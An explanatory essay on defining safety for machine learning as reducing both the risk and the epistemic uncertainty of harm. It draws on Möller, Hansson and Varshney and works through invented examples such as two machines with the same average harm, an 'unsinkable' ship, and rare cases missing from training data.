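# Defining safety for machine learning by harm, risk and uncertainty

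## What do harm, risk and the two kinds of uncertainty mean?

In machine learning, a program learns from examples how to make predictions, instead of following rules written by a programmer. Hospitals use such programs in diagnosis, lenders use them to approve or refuse loans, and courts use them to inform prison sentences. A wrong prediction in any of these settings can seriously damage someone's life, so it is natural to ask whether these programs are safe, as people have long asked about bridges and medicines.

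Engineers have many tests for safety, but each applies to only one kind of thing. Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, gives some examples in *Safety*, a chapter published by Manning. A safe toy has no lead paint and no parts small enough to choke on. A safe road has no bends sharper than a set limit, and a safe neighbourhood has little violent crime. None of these tests helps a lender decide whether a loan-approval model is safe. The lender needs to know what lead, sharp bends and violent crime have in common that makes each a matter of safety.

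Safety is defined generally as the reduction of both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful outcomes. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, credit this definition to the philosopher Niklas Möller and his colleagues, who meant it to apply to all engineered systems. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, applied it to learned models. Before that, Varshney and Alemzadeh write, notions of safety in machine learning were either tied to one application or of the "I know it when I see it" variety.

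### The parts of the definition

In this definition, a system yields an outcome that depends on its input and its state, and people may or may not want that outcome. For example, a boiler may heat the water or burst, and a diagnostic program may send a patient to the surgeon or home. Each outcome has a cost, a number for how bad it is. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest level of illness as one measure, and accident analysts often count deaths. Varshney concedes that in some cases society can measure these costs only "with difficulty".

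An unwanted outcome is a harm only if its severity passes a threshold. In a talk at the Carnegie Council, Varshney gave a wrong film recommendation as an example of an outcome that probably falls below that threshold. No calculation determines where the threshold should be.

Nobody knows in advance which outcome will occur, but a probability expresses how likely each one is as a number from 0 to 1. Some philosophers take probability to be a fact about the world, such as how often a valve sticks, and others take it to be the strength of somebody's belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) allows both readings.

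Risk is the expected cost of harm, the sum of each possible harm's cost multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, one accident has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and would kill two people, while another has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and would kill twenty. Both add the same amount to the risk, 0.002 expected deaths. Such a measure can cover both rare catastrophes and frequent, milder accidents, which the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) illustrates with a reactor meltdown and a car crash.

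Varshney's own paper defines risk as the expected cost *of harm*, while his paper with Alemzadeh defines it as the expected cost alone. Under the shorter definition, a million dull film recommendations would add up to a large risk. Adding "of harm" makes the total zero, because none of them passes the threshold for harm. The longer wording fits the rest of the definition better, since safety on this account concerns only harms.

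Calculating a risk this way requires knowing the probabilities, but even someone who knows them cannot tell what will happen next. This remaining uncertainty is called aleatoric, from the Latin word for dice. Someone who knows that a die is fair still cannot say how it will land. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more information could in principle reduce it, although Varshney adds that the information may be practically impossible to gather. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a person who does not know whether the grass snake is poisonous. The species has no poison, so there is no risk of poisoning, and the person could remove the uncertainty by looking it up.

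### Two machines with the same average

An invented example shows the two kinds of uncertainty. Machine A causes harm in 1% of its uses, and its owner knows this. Machine B comes from a factory that made two kinds of machine in equal numbers and didn't label them. One kind never causes harm, and the other causes harm in 2% of uses. B's owner doesn't know which kind it is. All the harms are equally severe, and what happens in one use has no effect on the next.

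For a single use, both machines have a 1% chance of causing harm, since B's chance is halfway between 0% and 2%. Over 100 uses, each machine averages one harm, so the risk is also the same, but the spread around that average differs.

| Harms in 100 uses | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 56.6% |
| One or two | 55.5% | 27.2% |
| Three or more | 7.9% | 16.2% |

A's column follows from the binomial formula, which gives the chance of exactly $k$ harms in 100 uses as $\binom{100}{k}\,0.01^k\,0.99^{100-k}$. For B, the same formula with a rate of 2% gives a 32.3% chance of three or more harms, but B has only an even chance of being the harmful kind, which halves the figure to 16.2%. B is more likely than A to hurt nobody, but also about twice as likely to hurt three or more people. This happens because B is the same kind for all 100 uses, so if it is the harmful kind, every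 use runs at the doubled rate.

Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. A's variance is 0.99. B's is 1.98, of which 0.98 comes from chance and 1.00 from not knowing which kind of machine it is. This division is much harder to make for a trained model. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) surveys methods for attempting it.

Suppose both owners now run tests. If B causes no harm in 100 trial uses, the probability that it is the harmful kind drops from 50% to about 12%. After 200 harmless uses it is below 2%, while a single harm at any point proves that B is the harmful kind. Testing doesn't lower the chance of harm from A, which is still 1% on the next use after a thousand trials. Only a change to the machine itself, such as a guard over the blade, would lower it.

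Testing B is useful because its owner can keep the machine if it is the harmless kind and scrap it if it is not, whereas A's owner would learn nothing new from a test. Testing does not make B itself any better, and half the time it shows that the rate is 2% rather than the 1% the owner had assumed.

A sceptic could object that the example gives too much information to show anything about ignorance, since B comes with even odds and the 16.2% is an ordinary probability. Bayesians, who hold that a rational person can put a probability on any open question, would say that the 16.2% leaves nothing out. Varshney acknowledges that some decision theorists think this way but still distinguishes risk from uncertainty.

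Now suppose nobody knows how many machines of each kind the factory made. The expected number of harms in 100 uses could be anything from 0 to 2, and the chance of three or more could be anything from 0% to 32%. A Bayesian will still choose a figure within each range, perhaps by assuming even odds again. But tests would change the Bayesian's figure for B and not the figure for A, so chance and ignorance still differ, whether or not one accepts assigning a probability to ignorance.

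Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, makes the more practical objection that people cannot hold in their heads the vast number of interconnected probabilities the Bayesian ideal requires. They simplify by treating many uncertain beliefs as certain for the time being.

Machine A is such a simplification. Hansson points out that the only clear cases of known probabilities are textbook dice and coins. The owner of a real machine would have to estimate the 1% from a record of use, and a record of 100 harms in 10,000 uses (also invented figures) would leave a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points either way. Calling the rate "known" treats that margin as negligible. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this as reasonable for the failure rate of a component with a long and well-documented history, but much less so for experts' estimates about a new type of component.

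How much is at stake also affects whether we treat something as certain. Hansson imagines that he has carefully checked a revolver and would say he knows it is empty. If somebody then pointed it at his head and asked whether to pull the trigger, he thinks it would be quite reasonable to say no and to talk about probabilities again.

### Three meanings of "risk"

Decision theory, machine learning and safety engineering give the word "risk" different technical meanings. Everyday speech adds more. Hansson notes that people call lung cancer a risk but also use the word for smoking, which is a cause of the disease. Safety engineers usually call such a cause a hazard.

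In decision theory, which studies how to choose well, "risk" describes what the chooser knows. People decide "under risk" when they know the probabilities, and "under uncertainty" when they know them only in part or not at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example of partial knowledge is knowing only that the chance of rain is between 0.1 and 0.4. Severity doesn't matter in this usage, so a one-penny bet on a fair coin is a decision under risk. A's owner also decides under risk. B's owner does too while the even odds are available, but decides under uncertainty without them.

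In supervised learning, as the National Academies describe it, every example in the training data pairs an input with the right answer, such as a photograph with the label "pedestrian". Training produces a function that maps inputs to answers, called the trained model, which can then make predictions for unlabeled inputs. A loss function gives each prediction a number for how bad it is, given the true answer. When the answer is itself a number, a common choice is the squared difference between the prediction and the true answer. If a model predicts a hospital stay of five days and the patient stays for three, the loss is 4.

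The risk of a model is its expected loss. Varshney writes it as

$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}[L(h(X),Y)],$$

where $h$ is the model, $X$ the input, $Y$ the true answer and $L$ the loss function. $R(h)$ is thus the average loss over all the cases that the model could meet, with likelier cases counting for more. Developers cannot calculate it, because they do not know how likely the various cases are. They choose the model with the lowest average loss on the training data instead, a method with the name of empirical risk minimisation.

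The formula for risk does not refer to injury. Suppose a film recommender is wrong four times in ten and a diagnostic program is wrong once in a hundred. If every error has a loss of 1, the recommender has a risk of 0.4 and the diagnostic program a risk of 0.01, even though only the diagnostic program's errors could kill someone.

Safety standards define risk in terms of harm. The vocabulary entry *risk* (2013) from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, defines it as a combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act, on the European Commission's website, uses nearly the same words. Neither definition explains how to combine probability and severity. Multiplying them gives the expected harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this use of "risk" entered risk analysis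 with an American study of reactor safety in 1975 and is now standard in many disciplines.

Regulators define risk in their own ways. The OPSS risk lexicon, from the British product-safety regulator, combines the level of a hazard with the likelihood that it will cause harm. ERA's *Risk*, from the European Union's railway agency, combines severity with frequency. The agency's glossary also records a much broader definition from the standard ISO 45001, under which risk is the "effect of uncertainty". With that definition, the general definition of safety would seem rather odd, because it would name uncertainty twice.

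Varshney uses "risk" to mean known probabilities, as decision theorists do, combined with severity, as the standards require. By this definition, machines A and B have exactly equal risk. The National Academies count a system as safe when its risk is below the tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in a given context. A regulator who applied this test to the average of one harm in 100 uses would have to pass both machines or fail both. Möller argues in the thesis *Safety and decision-making* that this view is too narrow, because an adequate concept of safety must include reducing uncertainty as well as risk.

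## Why is safety more than low risk?

Möller's case for a wider concept of safety starts from engineering practice. Engineers add strength, barriers and lifeboats well beyond what a calculation of risk would justify. *Safety and decision-making* argues that defining safety as only the reduction of risk can't fully explain these habits.

Some structural engineers disagree that safety is more than low risk. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* proposes that the probability of failure should replace the older idea of safety, or at least serve as its "only rational quantitative measure". Möller (2005), in *Analysing Safety*, objects that every real-world risk evaluation is an estimate made with limited knowledge, and that defining safety as the inverse of risk leaves out the limits of that knowledge.

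### Precautions beyond the calculated risk

Engineers calculate the risk of a large installation by probabilistic risk analysis. They list the ways it could fail, estimate a probability for each, and combine these probabilities with the consequences. Hansson (2006) argues in *Safe Design* that safe design means more than making this calculated risk as small as possible. One of his main examples is the Swedish plan for burying nuclear waste.

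The plan puts the waste in a copper canister strong enough to withstand every foreseeable strain. A layer of bentonite clay around the canister protects it from small movements of the rock and would filter any radioactive material that escaped. The canister and clay lie deep underground, in rock that would let as little of a leak as possible reach the surface. Hansson writes that the full series of barriers would be unnecessary by the usual standards of probabilistic risk analysis. The plan includes them all because the copper might fail in some way that nobody included in the calculation, and the clay might then still hold.

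The nuclear industry applies the same thinking to power plants under the name "defence in depth". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes it as a basic philosophy for designing and operating plants safely. Successive levels of protection should keep a single human error or equipment failure from causing harm.

Engineers' practices are weak evidence about what safety means, because engineers may take precautions for reasons other than safety. Hansson concedes that the extra barriers in Sweden can also serve to answer public opposition, though he doubts that they will necessarily reassure anyone. Fear of lawsuits or habit could explain other precautions. Hansson therefore needs to show that the precautions are reasonable, and to do so he considers what can make a calculation wrong.

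### Five sources of failure

A safety factor is the ratio between the load a structure can bear and the load it will face. If engineers build a bridge with a factor of 2, then by their calculations it can carry twice the greatest load it will meet in practice. Hansson reports that standard accounts of structural mechanics give five reasons for the extra strength:

1. loads may be higher than anyone foresaw;
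2. the material may be worse than anyone foresaw;
3. the theory of how the structure fails may be imperfect;
4. the structure may fail by a mechanism that nobody knows about;
5. people may make mistakes, for instance in the design.

Probability works best for loads and materials, because engineers can measure how both vary. They can break a hundred steel rods and plot their strengths, or use decades of wind records from a weather station. With enough data, a designer could in theory calculate how often the load will exceed the strength, and would not need the safety factor.

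A well-built structure fails only when the load is exceptionally high or the material exceptionally weak. The probability of failure therefore depends on the far ends, or tails, of the distributions, where there are hardly any data. Hansson notes that tests of materials often cannot distinguish a gamma distribution from a lognormal one. Both have a single hump and a longer tail on the right, and they nearly coincide in the middle but can differ greatly in the tails.

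To illustrate the size of the difference, suppose that rods have an average strength of 100 units, with a standard deviation of 20. The table gives the share of rods weaker than a given level under each curve.

| Strength below | Gamma | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 15.7% | 15.2% |
| 60 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| 40 | 0.0047% | 0.0003% |

A rod that carries a load of 40 has a safety factor of 2.5, based on average strength. Its chance of breaking is about 47 in a million if the gamma curve is right and 3 in a million if the lognormal curve is right. In a hundred tests, the laboratory would expect 15 or 16 rods with strengths below 80 and about one below 60, whichever curve is right. Even 10,000 tests would more likely than not produce no rod below 40. A few thousand tests might favour one curve by its shape in the middle, but other curves could fit the middle equally well and still differ at low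 strengths.

This uncertainty is epistemic, because more testing could in principle remove it. Hansson quotes the engineer T. L. Zhu, who wrote in 1993 that design by calculated reliability is more reasonable in theory, but that safety factors would still dominate "for a period" because statistical data were lacking. Zhu could well be right about loads and materials.

More data of this kind would not help with an imperfect theory, an unknown mechanism or a mistake. If the designer used the wrong formula, better figures for the steel will only make the wrong answer more precise. No one can count how often structures fail through mechanisms that no one has noticed yet. Metal fatigue, in which a part cracks under loads it has borne many times before, was once such a mechanism. Hansson finds it hard to see how anyone could adjust a calculation for the possibility that the calculation itself is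 wrong.

He may overstate the difficulty for human error. Firms can count the design mistakes found in past projects to estimate, at least roughly, how many to expect in the next one. They can learn much less from that count about how a particular undiscovered mistake would affect a particular bridge.

The behavior of people who use a new design is also hard to predict. Hansson cites evidence that drivers of cars with better brakes have driven faster or braked later, which cancels part of the safety gain. He doubts that anyone can put meaningful probabilities on such reactions before the product exists.

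Probabilistic analysis is still useful. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, recommend it for setting priorities and judging the effect of a safety measure. They argue that in most applications it cannot give an objective probability of failure, and that engineers need safety factors for the dangers it cannot handle.

### The "unsinkable" ship

The *Titanic* had sixteen watertight compartments and could float with four of them flooded. People believed it could not sink, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. About 1,500 people died when it sank in April 1912.

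Hansson imagines a shipbuilder who presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. According to a probabilistic analysis, the chance of sinking is extremely low. Lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they would be expected to save, and the same money could save many more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should include the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would then be a disaster.

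Some invented numbers make the reasoning easier to check. Suppose the calculated probability of sinking is $10^{-7}$ per voyage, or one in ten million. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is badly wrong, and in that case the ship has a 1 in 100 chance of sinking on any voyage. The overall probability for a single voyage is

$$0.999 \times 10^{-7} + 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 1.01 \times 10^{-5}.$$

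That is about one in 100,000, a hundred times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about the calculation. If the builder improved the hull until the calculated probability was $10^{-9}$, the total would still be about $10^{-5}$. The cost of each life saved is inversely proportional to the probability of sinking, so at a hundred times the probability, Hansson's 1,000 million dollars becomes about 10 million, and the lifeboats no longer look absurd.

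*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that when an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result is the probability "given that their argument is watertight". If the chance of a flaw in the argument is much larger than the calculated figure, the figure is suspect. The paper's test case is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared could destroy the Earth.

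*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses the same case. It reports that a physicist, Mangano, spoke of probabilities of disaster below $10^{-40}$, and it suggests something like a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the collider's safety assessment contains an error. A probability of $10^{-40}$ is negligible compared with that chance of error.

A faulty safety argument can still have a true conclusion, however, so an error in the assessment does not mean that the danger is real. The risk depends on the chance of disaster if the argument fails, which is usually the hardest number to find and more or less has to be guessed. In the ship example it was 1 in 100. If it were 1 in 100,000, doubt about the argument would add only $10^{-8}$ to the risk, and the builder's figure would be nearly right. If it were 1 in 10, the total risk would be about $10^{-4}$, almost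 a thousand times higher.

Safe voyages would reduce the doubt, just as harmless trials reduced the doubt about machine B, but each voyage would test the ship with passengers aboard. With the original numbers, the ship would need about 460 voyages without sinking before the doubt added no more than the calculated $10^{-7}$.

### Harm, probability, uncertainty and control

In 2006 Möller, Hansson and Martin Peterson set out the concept more fully in *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk*. They considered four possible dimensions of safety: the severity of harm, its probability, epistemic uncertainty and control. They included all of these except control.

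Control here means that what a person does reliably affects how likely or how severe the harm is. It does not belong in the definition of safety, even though a plane whose pilot cannot switch off the autopilot sounds less safe than one whose pilot can. Suppose one nuclear plant runs almost by itself and another depends on frequent decisions by badly trained staff. The automatic plant is safer, although its staff have less control. Excellent staff might not reverse this, since no human can adjust a reactor as fast as a well-designed automatic system.

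Control therefore affects a plant's safety only by lowering or raising the probability of an accident, so an account of safety that already includes this probability doesn't need to add control. A critic could argue that uncertainty, too, matters only through the probability of harm, which is in effect the Bayesian objection.

*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorts 24 principles from the safety-engineering literature into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of containing it, for example by using fireproof materials in place of flammable ones. Safety reserves include the extra strength built into a bridge. Safe fail covers devices such as the dead man's handle, which stops a train if the driver falls asleep. Procedural safeguards are things people do, such as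 training and inspection. Varshney later looked for counterparts of all four in machine learning.

Engineers' preference for inherently safe design is some of the best support for the argument. A factory could use flammable material and keep it cool, and an analyst might calculate the same tiny chance of fire as for fireproof material. According to Hansson, engineers would still prefer the fireproof material. They would have no reason to if they considered only the calculated risk, but they do if they suspect that the cooling could fail in a way the analyst missed, because fireproof material does not depend on cooling.

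Other sources divide the field differently. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), for example, uses the headings inherent, passive, active and procedural. The argument requires only that some of the principles make more sense as protection against ignorance than as reductions of a known risk, so the exact grouping does not matter.

### Can the doubt have a probability too?

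The ship example included a 1 in 1,000 chance that the builder's calculation was wrong. A Bayesian will say this was right, and that it makes a second concept besides risk unnecessary. On this view, the builder's mistake was to report a probability that assumed his calculation was correct. Once he reports the full $10^{-5}$, the expected harm is a reason to carry lifeboats.

Structural engineers have adopted much of the Bayesian approach. Vrouwenvelder (2014) explains in *Reliability based structural design* that they generally treat probability as a degree of belief. This lets them handle chance and missing knowledge in the same way, combine both in one decision, and update the result after an inspection.

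Vrouwenvelder adds that this approach should in principle cover every uncertainty, but that in practice engineers also rely on other tools, including quality assurance and robustness design, which aims to keep local damage from bringing down the whole structure. He divides hazards into those that designers foresaw and dealt with, those they knew in principle but ignored or failed to recognise, and those nobody could have foreseen. A probability model can include a hazard only if somebody has thought of it or has at least set aside some probability for "everything else".

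A single risk estimate can also hide how little the analyst knew. In *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles*, Aven imagines an analyst in the 1970s estimating the chance that an offshore diver will develop health problems over the next thirty years. The analyst sees no strong signs of trouble and estimates 1%. Many divers did become seriously ill. In another of Aven's examples, analysts give a 10% probability to a leak on an oil platform, assuming that a maintenance programme will work, but the platform's managers are worried about that assumption.

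A strict Bayesian would blame these failures on the analysts rather than the theory. The oil analysts should have put a probability on the maintenance programme failing, and the diving analyst should have spread his belief over a range of rates. That is fair, but it requires analysts to notice which assumptions are doubtful and estimate how bad things would be if each were false, and those were the hardest estimates to make for the ship.

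Clausen and Cantwell (2007) conclude in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* that safety-factor rules are methods for reaching a decision rather than criteria for what makes a decision right. This could settle part of the dispute, because a Bayesian can accept it. She can believe that the right bridge is the one with the best balance of expected costs and benefits, and still build with a safety factor of 2 because she trusts the rule more than her own estimate of how likely extreme events are.

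The Bayesian objection therefore refutes the claim that doubt cannot have a probability, but it does not justify the builder's $10^{-7}$ or any other calculated risk that leaves the doubt out. Even someone who has put everything into one number has reason to ask how much of it comes from ignorance, as the tests on machine B showed.

### Aven's wider meaning of "risk"

Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger, argued in 2009 that safety is the opposite of risk, provided that "risk" includes uncertainty. In Aven's view, a description of risk has to cover the consequences of an activity and the uncertainties about them, and look beyond expected values and probabilities.

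Aven counts doubt about the calculation as part of the risk, so the unsinkable ship is not low-risk even though its calculated probability of sinking is low. "Safe" and "low-risk" can then mean the same thing again. Möller and Hansson would call the ship low in risk but high in uncertainty. All three agree about the facts and agree that the builder has left out the doubt about the calculation, but they disagree about whether to call that doubt "risk" or "uncertainty".

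Aven's usage keeps the everyday link between safety and risk, but his "risk" is no longer a number that anyone can calculate and compare with a limit. The narrower "risk" is still such a number, though people have to remember that safety requires more than a low value. Varshney's definition uses the narrower sense, which fits machine learning usage better.

The older view of safety as low risk is still common enough to cause confusion. *What is safety?* (Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell, 2025) includes in its table of definitions the Society for Risk Analysis's definition of safety as "the antonym of risk". It also cites a 2006 paper by Möller, Hansson and Peterson for the definition of safety as a state of low risk, but that paper describes this view in order to reject it.

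### When knowing more makes nobody safer

If safety includes reducing uncertainty, it seems that bad news could make people safer. Learning that a disaster is certain removes a person's uncertainty about it but leaves them in the greatest possible danger.

Aven uses a similar example to argue against equating risk with uncertainty. One option has an even chance of killing a person, and another has a 0.9999 probability of killing that person. The outcome of the deadlier option is much less uncertain, and nobody would call it safer. The uncertainty in this example comes from chance, but missing knowledge raises the same problem. Suppose an inspector finds a crack that will certainly sink the "unsinkable" ship on its next voyage. The discovery removes any doubt about whether the ship will sink, but it doesn't make the ship safe.

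This version of the objection does not refute the general definition, which requires less risk as well as less uncertainty. The inspector's discovery raises the probability of sinking from about $10^{-5}$ to 1, so the ship has not become safer. The discovery can save everyone on board, but only if the owner acts on it, for example by keeping the ship in port.

The definition is harder to defend in a less dramatic case. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a patient needs an operation whose death rate could be anything from 1% to 9%, with plausible values averaging 5%. A large study then finds that the rate is exactly 5%. Her risk is the same as before, but the uncertainty about the rate is gone, so by the definition she is safer. If she was going to have the operation anyway, it is difficult to see how the study made her safer.

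In *Safe Design*, Hansson concedes that reducing uncertainty is, strictly speaking, a goal of knowledge rather than a practical goal. But he argues that it helps people make better decisions, and that someone who chooses the less uncertain of two options keeps the risk "within stricter bounds".

The reply works for some choices. An owner who picks machine A over machine B is sure to avoid B's possible 2% rate of harm, which matters over many uses. But for a person who uses either machine only once, the stricter bounds make no difference. A machine with stricter bounds can also be more harmful. A third machine known to cause harm in exactly 5% of uses has the strictest bounds possible, but B is safer whichever kind of machine B turns out to be.

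People want stricter bounds because they want the upper bound on the rate of harm to fall. They have no reason to want the lower bound to rise, as it did for the patient when the study ruled out a death rate of 1%. The reply therefore supports a weaker claim than the definition makes: reducing uncertainty improves safety when it lowers the highest plausible rate of harm, or when someone can use the new knowledge to choose differently.

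Lifeboats do the first of these, even though the captain learns nothing new about whether the ship will sink. Suppose the ship carries 2,000 people, all of whom would die in a sinking without boats, and that boats would save 95% of them. Without boats, the expected number of deaths per voyage is 0.0002 if the builder's calculation is right and 20 if it is wrong. With boats, the figures are 0.00001 and 1, so an error in the calculation adds about 1 expected death per voyage instead of about 20.

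Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Engineering* describes safety measures as protection against uncertainty. That description fits lifeboats and safety factors, whereas inspection and testing reduce uncertainty.

### Safety as the ability to succeed

All of these accounts define safety by what could go wrong. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, proposes studying what goes right instead, and defining safety as the ability to succeed when conditions vary. He calls this approach Safety-II and the older focus on failures Safety-I. A hospital using Safety-II would study how its nurses get through an ordinary night with too few beds, as well as the night a patient received the wrong drug.

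Practitioners have not settled on either idea. Raheemy and colleagues asked 518 people in North America "what is safety?" and no single definition emerged. About half of the respondents were safety professionals, and many came from construction, utilities, and oil and gas. The survey shows that experienced people disagree, but it cannot show how common each view is because the respondents had volunteered.

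Hollnagel's approach may well reveal weaknesses that accident reports miss, especially where accidents are rare. But its definition of safety is too broad for Varshney's purpose. A film recommender that nearly always pleases its users has a great ability to succeed, but it would be odd to call it safe for that reason. Aven (2022) argues in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II* that the concepts of risk analysis remain useful for understanding and judging these newer approaches. A hospital that studies its successes still has to decide which of them matter for safety by asking what harm a failure would have caused.

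## How does the definition apply to a machine-learning system?

In 2016 machine learning had no safety rules comparable to the limit on lead in toys. Varshney saw this as a reason to start from the general definition, which can apply to a field before anyone has written rules for it. He compared the definition with empirical risk minimisation, the principle behind most trained models, and concluded that the principle deals with risk but not epistemic uncertainty.

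### The two formulas

Written out in full, the risk of a model, or its expected loss, is

$$R(h) = \iint_{\mathcal{X}\times\mathcal{Y}} L(h(x),y)\, f_{X,Y}(x,y)\, dx\, dy.$$

Here $x$ is a possible input, such as a patient's record, and $y$ is a possible true answer, such as the number of days the patient stays in hospital. The sets of all possible inputs and answers are $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{Y}$. As before, $h$ is the model, so $h(x)$ is its prediction, and $L$ is the loss function. The probability density $f_{X,Y}$ describes how likely each combination of record and stay is. The two integrals add up the loss over every combination, weighted by that density.

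Since developers do not know $f_{X,Y}$, they take a training set of $m$ pairs, $(x_1,y_1)$ to $(x_m,y_m)$, and assume that each pair is an independent draw from it. They replace the integrals with an average over these pairs, the empirical risk:

$$R_m^{emp}(h) = \frac{L(h(x_1),y_1) + \dots + L(h(x_m),y_m)}{m}.$$

In an invented example, a model predicts stays of 5, 2 and 7 days for three patients who actually stayed 3, 2 and 8 days. The squared differences are 4, 0 and 1, so the empirical risk, which is their average, is 5/3, or about 1.67. Training searches a set of candidate models, $\mathcal{H}$, for the one with the lowest empirical risk.

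A model can have a low empirical risk, which is its average loss on the training data, and still have a high true risk. A model that stored every past patient's record and length of stay would have an empirical risk of zero and be useless for a new patient. As the number of examples grows, the empirical risk of every candidate model converges to its true risk, provided that the set of candidates is not too rich. With few examples, developers limit how complex the candidates can be or add a penalty for complexity, a method called structural risk minimisation. They have to decide which models to prefer before seeing the data, using an assumption called an inductive bias, for instance that length of stay changes smoothly with age.

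Varshney and Alemzadeh think machine learning has an advantage over other kinds of engineering because its formula includes an explicit loss, which training automatically lowers. The designer of a chemical plant often has no such quantity to minimise. But the advantage is real only if the loss measures harm, and it usually measures prediction error. Even a loss function that measured harm perfectly would leave some dangers out of the average.

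### Training data from the wrong distribution

The formula for empirical risk works only if the training pairs come from $f_{X,Y}$, the distribution of the data the model will be used on. If they come from a different distribution, collecting more of them brings the average closer to the risk for the wrong population. A hospital that trains a model on data from a million adults will know very precisely how well the model works on adults but may still know little about how well it works on children.

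Developers can correct for some differences. Suppose that only 10% of the patients in the training data are over 65, but half of the patients at the clinic that will use the model are. The developer can multiply each older patient's loss by 5 and each younger patient's loss by 5/9, so that each group has half the total weight. This requires knowing both age distributions, and it assumes that the relationship between a patient's record and length of stay is the same in both places. Varshney points out that sometimes nobody can know which distribution the training data came from, which makes such corrections impossible.

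Varshney and Alemzadeh give an example from IBM, which wanted to predict which employees would resign in the next six months so that it could offer them a raise or something similar. The developers used personnel and pay records, and a few of the useful predictors concerned contract clauses that required some employees from a company IBM had acquired to stay for a fixed period. These clauses helped explain past resignations but would not help predict future ones.

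A standard test would probably have missed this problem. Developers usually hold back part of their data and check the model on it, but the employees in that part would have come from the same years, with the same clauses in force. The team noticed the problem because it had insisted on a model that people could read. It used decision trees converted into a list of if-then rules, and someone who knows the company can see that a rule about an old acquisition won't apply in future. The method depends on having such a person, because the rule itself doesn't show that it is out of date.

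The same project mislabeled some employees. The team counted employees who had resigned as leavers and everyone still at IBM as stayers, but some of the stayers were about to resign. If there were 10,000 stayers and 4% would leave within six months (invented figures), 400 of them had the wrong label. These 400 would tend to resemble the leavers, so the model would learn to underestimate the chance that people like them resign. The team could have avoided this by taking the records as they stood six months earlier and checking who had left since. But those records would have been older, and the company would have had more time to change since then.

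### Cases with no precedent in the data

Even data drawn from the right distribution can leave large parts of the input space empty. The IBM records included one employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion, and no one similar. Varshney and Alemzadeh write that the prediction for this employee had to rely completely on inductive bias.

Suppose that resignations rise steadily with years since the last promotion, and that nearly all the data are about people with fewer than ten years. A straight-line model would continue the rise to year 17 and predict a high chance that the Australian employee resigns. A decision tree whose last split is at eight years would give that employee the same prediction as someone with nine years. Both models could fit everyone else equally well, and the one unusual record is too little evidence to choose between them.

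Minimising risk does not prevent errors on rare kinds of case, because each kind adds almost nothing to the average. Suppose one kind of patient makes up 1 in 100,000 cases. A model that is always wrong about these patients has an error rate only 0.001 percentage points higher than if it were always right about them. A training set of 10,000 cases has about a 90% chance of containing no such patient, and then the model's predictions for them have no effect on the empirical risk.

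But there may be many rare kinds of patient. If there are a thousand, each as rare as this one, together they make up 1% of cases. About nine in ten of those kinds will be missing from the training set, so a doctor using the model would see a patient of a kind it wasn't trained on about once in every 110 cases.

More data from the same source would eventually help with rare cases, but not when the data come from the wrong population. However, it takes about 300,000 examples to have a 95% chance of including even one patient of a 1-in-100,000 kind, and the model may not learn much from one example. The team at IBM instead sent unusual employees' records to a person for inspection. To do this, developers need a way to recognise unusual cases, and the model's own confidence is a poor guide. Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning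 with Ontologies* that a model can be fairly confident in a wrong prediction about a class of object it never saw in training.

### Fifty patients

Varshney's remaining concern is that a trained model handles only a limited number of cases in use, whereas the theory describes what happens as the number of training examples grows. The model's average loss on the cases it handles, which he calls the operational risk, can be much higher than the true risk, even for the best possible model.

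Suppose a diagnostic model has a true error rate of 1% and a small clinic uses it on 50 patients. The expected number of errors is 0.5, and a single error would give the clinic an observed error rate of 2%, double the true one. By the binomial formula, the chance of at least one error is about 40%, and the chance of three or more, an error rate of at least 6%, is about 1.4%. With 500 patients, the chance of an observed error rate of at least 2% is about 3%, and with 5,000 it is less than one in a hundred million.

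Varshney classes this as epistemic uncertainty, but it looks like chance. The 1% is known, as it was for machine A, and testing the model on another million patients would not change the 1.4%.

Some of this uncertainty may still be epistemic, meaning that someone could remove it by finding out more. The 1% could be an average over two groups of patients, with the model erring 0.5% of the time for 95% of patients and 10.5% of the time for an unusual 5%. The chance of three or more errors among the clinic's 50 patients is then about 91% if they all belong to the unusual group and about 0.2% if none do. The clinic could find out which figure applies by looking at its patients' records. In his Carnegie Council talk, *When it comes to machine learning, are safety and ethics the same thing?*, Varshney describes a similar danger, that the few cases in use might by chance fall in a part of the space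 where the model does badly.

But if the clinic gets unusual patients because it is a specialist clinic, the problem is distribution shift, which Varshney has listed. If it gets them by chance, 1.4% is the right figure before they arrive, and the uncertainty is aleatoric. Either way, the small number of cases does not add a separate kind of epistemic uncertainty. Varshney's slides *Interpretable Machine Learning for Safety and Teaming* (2022) list only the wrong distribution and the missing regions under epistemic uncertainty. Slides are short, so the omission may not mean that he changed his mind, but the shorter list is more accurate.

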